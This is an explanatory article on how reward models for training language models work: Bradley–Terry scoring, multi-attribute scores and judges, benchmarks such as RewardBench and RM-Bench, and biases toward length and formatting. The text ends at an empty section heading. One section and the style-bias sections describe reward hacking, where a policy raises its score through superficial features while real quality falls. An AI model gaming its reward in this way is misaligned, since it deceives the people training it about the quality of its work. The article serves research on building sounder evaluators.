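# Single-score reward models and aspect-by-aspect judgements in training language models

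## How a reward model learns one number from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the output of another model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models late in training, when the language model can already write fluent text and the remaining task is to make its answers good. Because it is hard to write a rule for what makes an answer good, developers usually show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to predict those choices. The classical reward model gives each answer a single number for overall quality. Some developers instead split the judgement, either into separate scores for named aspects of quality, such as factuality and style, or into a list of written criteria that a language model checks one at a time. Both alternatives came after the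 single number and are easiest to understand as changes to it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a model of human preferences. Before RLHF, the language model learns to predict text during pre-training, then learns from examples to answer requests during instruction tuning. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects actions. Here, an action is a response to a prompt.

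Training a reward model starts with preference pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Developers ask for comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert says that Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale that forced a choice, while other interfaces allow a tie. Before training, almost every developer reduces the annotator's answer to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strongly the annotator felt and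 why.

Some pairs can be labelled without a human annotator. For a mathematics problem, the chosen response can be a correct solution and the rejected response an incorrect one. Language models also label pairs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to work from 2022 that combined human labels for helpfulness with machine labels for harmlessness.

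Next, the developers build the reward model by adding a small final layer, or *head*, to a language model. The head converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. The developers train this *scalar reward model* until the chosen responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

Finally, the policy trains against the reward model. It writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each response as a whole, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The quantity to maximise is

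average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used a β of 0.05 in their main training runs. With that value, a response that has become ten times as probable adds 2.3 to the average and so reduces the reward by about 0.12. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement and is least trustworthy on text unlike its training data.

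### The Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair records only which response won, so something has to link wins to scores. The standard link is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments built on paired comparisons. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score r, the rule becomes

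P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For each pair, training minimises the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected response 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is σ(1.0), or 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the same scores would have produced a loss of 1.31. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 3.0 in favour of the chosen response gives 95% and a loss of 0.05. Pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore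 have little effect on training, and most of the correction comes from pairs it orders wrongly or barely separates.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same 73% and the same loss, so a score of zero has no special meaning and a response that scores 2.0 is not twice as good as one that scores 1.0. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss never directly compares scores across prompts. A poem that scores 2.0 is not necessarily better than an answer to a tax question that scores 1.0. Lambert warns that picking the highest-scoring responses from a whole collection, instead of the best one for each prompt, can favour easy prompts.

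The formula is an assumption about how people choose. Lambert describes it as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stuck. For Llama 2, Meta modified it by subtracting a margin from the score difference when annotators had expressed a strong preference. If annotators had given the two responses in the example above ratings of 5 and 2, the margin could be 3. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 would then give a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.31, which pushes the model to widen the gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

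### Selecting with a score, and exploiting it

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n selection*, which involves no reinforcement learning. The policy writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy, but developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning responses, which is called rejection sampling. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA built part of the chat data for a recent model this way, with another developer's model writing several candidate replies to each prompt and an NVIDIA reward model selecting the best.

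Both selection and reinforcement learning search for responses that score highly, but a response can score highly for the wrong reason. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its reward while the quality the reward is meant to measure stays the same or falls. This can happen without any intent. If the reward model overrates a superficial feature, responses with that feature tend to score higher, and training makes them more common.

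To study the effect, researchers need a measure of quality that the policy does not train on. They often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a gold model with 70 billion parameters labels the preference pairs, and much smaller scalar reward models learn from those labels. Best-of-n selection then uses the small models, while the gold model measures the real gain. This method is cheap and repeatable, but the gold model's errors carry over into the results.

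*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports on a policy trained against a judge, a language model that evaluates responses in text and that had been specially trained for this role. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rate chess players, but had dropped to 501 by step 460 of training. A policy trained against an untuned version of the same judge was at 542 at that step. The tuned judge was therefore the better one to train against earlier in training, but the worse one by step 460. How good a reward model is depends partly on when training stops.

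### Measuring a reward model

Running a full training experiment for every candidate reward model is expensive, so most comparisons of reward models use *pairwise accuracy*, the share of preference pairs in which the model picks the response marked as better. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap between scores, so 2.0 and 1.0 count the same as 1.01 and 1.0.

*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of prompts that anyone can use to compute this accuracy. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it contains 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

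RewardBench 2, the successor by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the topic of the request) and ties (prompts with several equally right answers). In every domain except ties, the evaluator has to find the one correct response among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness better for picking the best of several responses (best-of-n selection) than for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt, on tests ranging from school mathematics to programming, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected responses. One would hope for a correlation about this high, since the benchmark and best-of-n selection pose nearly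 the same task. The team also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. There, the benchmark separated poor reward models from decent ones but not decent ones from good ones, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different instruction-tuned model than the starting policy, even if the reward model ranked near the top.

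*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top reward models of its time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Accuracy shows reasonably well which reward model is better at choosing between two existing responses, but it only weakly predicts which one will train the better policy.

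### Three forms of evaluator

Evaluators come in three main forms. A scalar reward model has one head and returns one number. A *multi-attribute reward model* has the same basic design but returns several numbers, one for each named aspect, which the developer must combine. A *judge*, also known as a generative reward model, writes its assessment as text and ends with a verdict or a rating. It may be an ordinary language model given suitable instructions or one trained further for the purpose. Reinforcement learning requires a number, so developers must convert the judge's text into one. Across all three forms, Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, also distinguishes between scoring a response on its own and comparing it with another.

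For open-ended tasks, developers' own reports in 2026 most often describe using a judge. The most explicit account of the change is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), in which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek drops scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify and has the policy itself act as the judge, with training data built around rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference answer and penalizes excessive length. Where a program can check the answer, many developers use no reward model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, describes a programming exercise in which code earns 1 for full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise.

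NVIDIA made the move a little earlier. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge that reads the conversation and two candidate responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of both, and then gives each a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. NVIDIA's stated reason is that judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps the approach and adds written principles for the judge to follow, which let the developers steer the policy on subjects such as safety.

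Single-score models are still used, partly because a judge that reasons at length must generate a lot of text for every response it grades. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) tries to reduce this overhead by combining quick scores and written reasoning in one model. Another reason is that single-score models can be more consistent. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a mixture of fixed rules, judges and outcome reward models, which rate a response as a single unit. The outcome models train efficiently and vary less than the judges from one assessment to the next, but they are easier to exploit. The clearest examples of multi-attribute models are older, such as NVIDIA's 2024 Nemotron-4 report, which Zhong and colleagues cite and which predates the company's switch to judges.

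A judge can give one overall verdict or score each aspect of a response separately. NVIDIA's latest recipe uses separate scores in the alignment stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, where the policy's reward is the mean of the rubric scores. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) likewise starts its reward for tool-use tasks with the share of required criteria that a response meets, then subtracts for prohibited content.

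## What a single preference label leaves out

When a rater marks response A as better than response B, the label records the choice but not the reasons for it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of comparing two mushrooms, which can show that someone prefers one but not whether its colour, shape or weight made the difference. Two responses to a prompt differ in far more ways than two mushrooms do, so the label leaves even more possible reasons open.

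Information about a response's quality can be lost in three places. The label may not record why one response was preferred. The reward model's internal representation of the response may fail to capture some aspect, such as factual accuracy. Or the representation may capture that aspect, but the final step that turns it into one number may give the aspect too little weight. The remedy depends on where the loss occurs, because adding separate output scores does not recover a reason that nobody recorded.

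### One label, several explanations

Suppose that quality has only two aspects, accuracy and polish, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

reward = w1 × accuracy + w2 × polish

Suppose a reward model scores each response as w1 times its accuracy plus w2 times its polish. In every training pair, the better response leads by 1 point on both aspects, and raters choose it 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 95% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 3. The gap in every pair is w1 + w2, so any two weights with that sum fit the data equally well. But the individual weights determine which answer scores higher when the model compares a correct but plain answer (accuracy 1, polish 0) with a wrong but polished one (accuracy 0, polish 1).

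| Weights (accuracy, polish) | Gap in every training pair | Correct plain answer minus wrong polished answer | Predicted preference for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | +3 | 95% |
| (2, 1) | 3 | +1 | 73% |
| (0, 3) | 3 | −3 | 5% |

Only pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other more polished can distinguish the three models. Adding more pairs like those already in the training set would not help. Testing on held-out pairs of that kind would not help either, because all three models would pick the better response every time. A small penalty on the squared weights, a common statistical tie-breaker, would select (1.5, 1.5), which rates the correct answer and the wrong one as equally good.

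Real reward models show the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data. On other data their scores diverged, most of all between models built from different pre-training runs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a formula much like the one above to describe the danger for training. In that formula, the reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature. If the two are correlated in the preference data but not in use, a reward that predicted choices well can lead the policy to produce fewer acceptable responses.

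In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. They found that responses emphasising environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, after controlling for length. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these responses because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The annotators are unlikely to have disliked the subject itself, since 75% of them identified as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise irrelevance, or to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

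A judge's written reasons do not remove the ambiguity, because a label shows only whether the verdict is right. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones. They estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict with a flawed critique 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34% and a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters 44%. Right answers with faulty reasoning were much rarer on mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is far less likely than in a choice between two responses. The figures may be somewhat too high, because a sound reason that the human critic did not mention would count as a flaw.

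Developers can reduce the ambiguity by choosing better pairs. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) recommends pairs that differ in one controlled way. Many existing pairs are much less controlled. Those in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, are just two replies to the same Reddit post. Pairs can also be too easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach a model about format but not about subtle truthfulness.

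Another option is to ask raters for their reasons. Peng and colleagues asked raters which features mattered to their choice and treated the rest as irrelevant. If a rater mentions only accuracy, their method creates an extra training pair by swapping the polish of the two responses and keeping the label. In the worked example, the preferred response in the new pair leads by 1 on accuracy and trails by 1 on polish. That rules out the weights (0, 3) and favours (3, 0). On a mushroom-foraging task and a flight-booking task, the method needed fewer comparisons than labels alone to learn an accurate reward, and a user study found no significant increase in effort. However, both tasks have a short list of known features, unlike open-ended writing.

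In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ran two experiments with about 450 people each. Each participant made 20 choices, either between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. The researchers then fitted a model of each person's preferences using only ten named dimensions that a language model had proposed, such as emotional depth for films or privacy for dilemmas. This predicted held-out choices better than a model built on ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

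Letting people correct the model's guesses about their reasons had mixed results. For dilemmas, it added another 4.5 or 2.3 points, depending on the format. For films, one format added 2.6 points and the other added nothing, yet participants preferred the profile it gave them. People can evidently endorse an account of their preferences that does not predict their choices any better. The team also generated 15 dimensions for chatbot responses but did not run a human experiment on them. These dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between responses, against about 15% for films and dilemmas.

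### What drives the choices

A single label doesn't record why a response won, but thousands of labels together can show which features go with winning. Some researchers have a language model suggest reasons for recorded choices, as in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025). Movva and colleagues looked for features without choosing them in advance. They converted both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and took the difference. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network which here described each difference with about four features out of 32. They had a language model name the features and used a regression to measure how well each one predicted the winner.

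Across seven datasets, these features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. They also matched annotators' explanations of their choices fairly well. In a sample of 5,000 pairs with explanations, at least one active feature fitted the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

People rewarded different behaviour in different datasets. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and the winning response was often the unsafe one. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on LMArena and Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may be training one reward model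 on contradictory preferences.

The same study shows how much the labels alone can matter. Movva and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on LMArena votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. After they reversed up to 1,000 labels in which voters had favoured an unsafe response over a refusal, the reward model still produced a single number, but its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the other parts.

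Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how much weight people give to accuracy.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compared what drives human choices with what drives a model's. Their method, PROFILE, covers 13 factors, including length, fluency and the share of incorrect facts. To score a factor, they take the number of pairs in which the preferred response has more of it, subtract the number in which the preferred response has less, and divide the result by the total number of pairs.

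For summaries of Reddit posts, human choices were most closely tied to whether the summary kept the intent of the original. To find out what models favour when they write, the researchers asked them for summaries that would deserve marks from 1 to 5 and compared them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 mainly made summaries longer when asked for higher marks. Models came much closer to people when they judged summaries than when they wrote them. GPT-4o's ranking of the factors had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking when it judged, but only 0.16 when it wrote. This is encouraging for using models as judges, and the researchers had some success in using a model's judgements to improve its writing.

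Similar priorities do not guarantee similar choices, though. One version of the open model Tulu 2.5 reached a correlation of 0.64 as a judge but agreed with the human raters on only 52% of pairs, barely better than guessing. PROFILE also scores each factor separately. Longer summaries tend to contain more facts, so a preference that is really about content can be attributed to length, just as a preference for accuracy can be attributed to polish in the worked example.

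### Pooling raters who want different things

So far, each label has had one set of reasons behind it. Developers usually combine labels from many raters, who may want different things. Suppose that 60% of raters firmly want a brief answer and 40% firmly want a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry model matches the 60% win rate by giving the brief answer a lead of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

A single-score reward model would give brief answers the same lead in score whether 60% of raters always preferred them or every rater was nearly indifferent and chose them 60% of the time. Giving everyone a brief answer would disappoint the other 40% of people every time in the first case, but would do little harm in the second.

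Reinforcement learning turns this modest lead into a near-certainty. In theory, training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of the brief answer over the detailed one by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.05 and the policy starts out equally likely to write either answer, it ends up more than 3,000 times as likely to write the brief one.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. Examples include the rater's identity, the objective the rater was told to apply and, where a prompt is ambiguous, the rater's reading of it. They prove that a scalar reward model trained on a pool of such choices, with unlimited data and pairs drawn at random, ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The name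 comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way.

At the minimum of the training loss, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals its average win rate in the data. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

A Borda count reflects how often people prefer a response, but not how strongly. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including it is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of the labels go against it, so the reward model scores a response that includes it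 1.39 lower than one that leaves it out. Counting votes can still be the safer choice, since it limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling still generally ranks responses by their average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise, with the same distribution for every response. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context affects some responses more than others, as with the Pell Grant. They proved that no method using only comparisons can always recover the right order in such cases, however much data it has, because someone who cares a little gives the same label as someone who cares a great deal.

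The ranking can also depend on which alternatives the raters saw, because the Borda count averages over those alternatives. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this as a reason to use a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one raters will prefer, without scoring either separately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained scalar reward models on each half and on both together, then had each model score a safe and a harmful reply to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%.

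They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, meant to reflect how much its value depends on the hidden context. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy at recognising helpful responses was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. Ranking by the average instead did not reduce the rate, which was 32.1%.

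If developers record which rater made each choice, they can measure some of the disagreement directly. In Community Alignment, raters disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

### Whether the single number is at fault

A reward model might also fail to represent an aspect of quality at all. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked for this with MRMBench, a benchmark that tests a reward model's internal representation instead of its score. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to predict one of six aspects from the representation: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that the reward model's final layer could use.

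The best reward model in the main comparison, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 79.6% on the easy version, which has two labels per aspect. A baseline using the same underlying model averaged 75.2%. On the hard version, which has three labels, the averages were 67.0% and 62.0%. Correctness was especially difficult there, and the same reward model scored only 51.5%. No model did well on all six aspects.

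These results suggest that the reward models' representations are incomplete, but the benchmark has weaknesses. Five reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, probably because their probes always predicted the more common label. A successful probe also shows only that the representation contains the information. The score may barely depend on that information, because the final layer computes a weighted sum of the representation and can give an aspect a weight close to zero.

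Additional inputs can supply some of the information a representation misses. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four measurements alongside the text: length, toxicity, whether the response is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, the models' ability to tell chosen from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four measurements can in principle be worked out from the text, so the models had apparently not made full use of it. But predicting the labels better does not necessarily mean judging responses better, since raters may favour length for its own sake.

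The single number itself is arguably not the problem. If the right weights are known and fixed, say 2 for accuracy and 1 for polish, the weighted sum ranks responses exactly as someone with both scores would. More generally, a single number can express any consistent ranking of a finite set of responses, including one that puts every harmless response above every harmful one. The weights can also change from prompt to prompt, because the reward model takes the prompt as input.

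A single score is inadequate when the right weight for each aspect depends on information the reward model isn't given, such as who is asking, or when a developer wants to change the weights later. It also doesn't show which aspect lowered it. Nor can it represent cyclic group preferences. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three responses the same score.

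Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, try to preserve the disagreement between raters that a single score hides. They cite a dataset in which several people rated the helpfulness of the same responses from 0 to 4. For 43% of the responses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least 2 points apart. Their model, DRM, refines random noise into scores for 19 attributes in ten steps, guided by a frozen language model's representation of the response. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of scores, which can have several peaks.

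DRM produced separate peaks for 63% of the responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings. But it also did so for 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most 1 point, so separate peaks are only a rough sign of disagreement.

Across five benchmarks, DRM averaged 66.2, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, which was trained on the same data but predicts one fixed value per attribute. This is some evidence for the new design, but not for the value of a richer output, because the researchers averaged DRM's scores into one number for the comparison. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model of similar size, had the highest average in their table, 76.9. The researchers do not consider it directly comparable because of the scale of its training data, but it shows that a single-score model can outperform DRM when trained on enough good data.

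The distribution was most useful for identifying uncertain decisions. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of cases in which DRM was least certain, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark and by an average of 2.8 points on another. When they kept every case, penalising responses with widely spread scores improved DRM's choices by less than 0.4 points.

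## Preference for style over correct content

In most preference data, the better answer also tends to be longer and more neatly formatted. A reward model can therefore predict many human choices from appearance alone, as in the earlier example of accuracy and polish. The imbalance need not be large. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites measurements in which the longer response won 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. The scores of reward models trained on such data correlated strongly with length.

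Detecting a preference for style over correctness requires test pairs in which the correct answer looks worse. In many older pairs, a strong language model wrote the chosen response and a weak one wrote the rejected response, so the correct answer doesn't look worse. Some pairs also unintentionally reveal the preferred answer through formatting. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, the preferred answers to RewardBench's mathematics prompts often put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the words "# Answer". A reward model that favoured boxes would do well on those prompts without checking any mathematics.

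### RM-Bench's nine comparisons

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that varies correctness and style separately. It has more than 1,300 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to get a version with a factual error. Human annotators then checked both. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, the wrong response either refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game, or complies with a harmful one.

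Each response comes in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed plain-text answer, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

In one example, the question is what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave it 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. Best-of-n selection among the three would therefore have returned the longer wrong answer.

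The chat results for another reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, show the same effect on a larger scale. Each cell gives the share of prompts on which the model scored the correct response higher.

| Correct response | Wrong response concise | Wrong response detailed | Wrong response in Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.61% | 3.83% | 2.19% |
| Detailed | 99.45% | 66.12% | 49.73% |
| Markdown | 100.00% | 80.33% | 66.67% |

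RM-Bench reduces the matrix to three figures:

- *Easy accuracy* averages the cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the more elaborate style: (99.45 + 100.00 + 80.33) / 3 = 93.3%.
- *Normal accuracy* averages the diagonal, where the styles match: (83.61 + 66.12 + 66.67) / 3 = 72.1%.
- *Hard accuracy* averages the cells above the diagonal, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style: (3.83 + 2.19 + 49.73) / 3 = 18.6%.

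A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would have roughly the same accuracy on all three. If its scores depended only on style, it would get 100%, 50% and 0%. These average 50%, so the overall average can't distinguish this model from one that picks at random.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from length. Adding Markdown only to the wrong answer cut accuracy from 66% to 50%, but pairing a concise correct answer with a detailed wrong one cut it to 4%. The concise chat answers average about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the detailed ones 350 to 400, so they differ in content as well as style. Some readers might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one mistake to a single correct sentence. RM-Bench always counts that choice as wrong, so these comparisons are a harsh test of style bias.

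Hard accuracy alone can also mislead, because a model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard accuracy of the 20 leading models in the original results, at 69.4%, but its easy accuracy was only 57.5%, apparently because it favoured plainer responses.

### How far the gap has closed

In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average on RM-Bench. Its accuracy on hard pairs was 46.6% overall, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. A few models with lower averages did better on hard pairs, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B-Reward at 56.1%.

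A year later, a scalar reward model of the same size had almost closed the gap. The best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scored 97.6% on easy pairs and 93.5% on hard ones. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Its normal accuracy was 96.9%, so it was much better at finding errors and also less affected by style.

The main change was in the data. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million, using human annotators and language models to check the labels. The best version also learned from some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed. In a smaller experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for annotators who also had written guidance and could use search engines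 and other tools. Such tools let annotators check an answer, which makes it easier to reject one that is polished but wrong.

The data explained only part of this result. The same 26 million pairs produced a hard accuracy of only 70.1% in a model of the same size built on Qwen3, and 54.8% in a much smaller one.

| Scalar reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
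| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, best version (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

Reward models trained on smaller public datasets still prefer style over correct content. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained one on Gemma 2 9B in 2026 and measured 87.6% accuracy on easy pairs and 42.4% on hard ones. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *PaTaRM* that preference training could make the problem worse. Before training, Qwen3-8B reached 62.8% accuracy on hard pairs when prompted to act as a judge. A scalar reward model built from it reached 56.2%, although accuracy on easy pairs rose from 79.5% to 84.6%. A model trained on the same data to write criteria before scoring reached 74.7% on hard pairs.

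*Open Rubric System* (2026) likewise reports scalar models that exceed 90% on easy pairs and fall below 50% on hard ones. It attributes this to a fundamental limitation of the single score, claiming that it cannot change its emphasis to suit the responses. The best Skywork model is a clear counterexample, which shows that a single score can resist style bias, though it usually doesn't without unusually good training data.

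### Bold text, lists and emojis

RM-Bench treats formatting as a single feature. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines individual features, including bold text, lists, exclamation marks, links and emojis. In about 50,000 human votes from LMArena, lists appeared in 39% of winning responses and 32% of losing ones, while bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. The difference for bold text was larger when GPT-4 chose between responses on another benchmark, where it appeared in 43% of winners and 17% of losers. These figures don't prove that humans or GPT-4 chose responses because of their formatting, since better chatbots may also format more.

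The researchers tested GPT-4 and the reward models more directly. They removed a given feature from responses that had it and compared the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. An evaluator indifferent to the feature would choose each version about half the time.

| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
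| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

The biases vary between models, so no single correction will suit all of them. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX further trained to remove several known biases, still favoured bold text and had a stronger bias towards lists than FsfairX. However, an even split is not always the right target, because people can reasonably prefer a list when it makes instructions easier to follow. The bias matters most when formatting outweighs a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues found cases where bold text led GPT-4 to choose the response with worse content.

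Very little data is enough to create such a bias. A reward model trained on a preference dataset with all list responses removed chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the version with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised that rate to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the rate at which the model chose bold versions from 57.5% to 88%.

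### From the reward model to the policy

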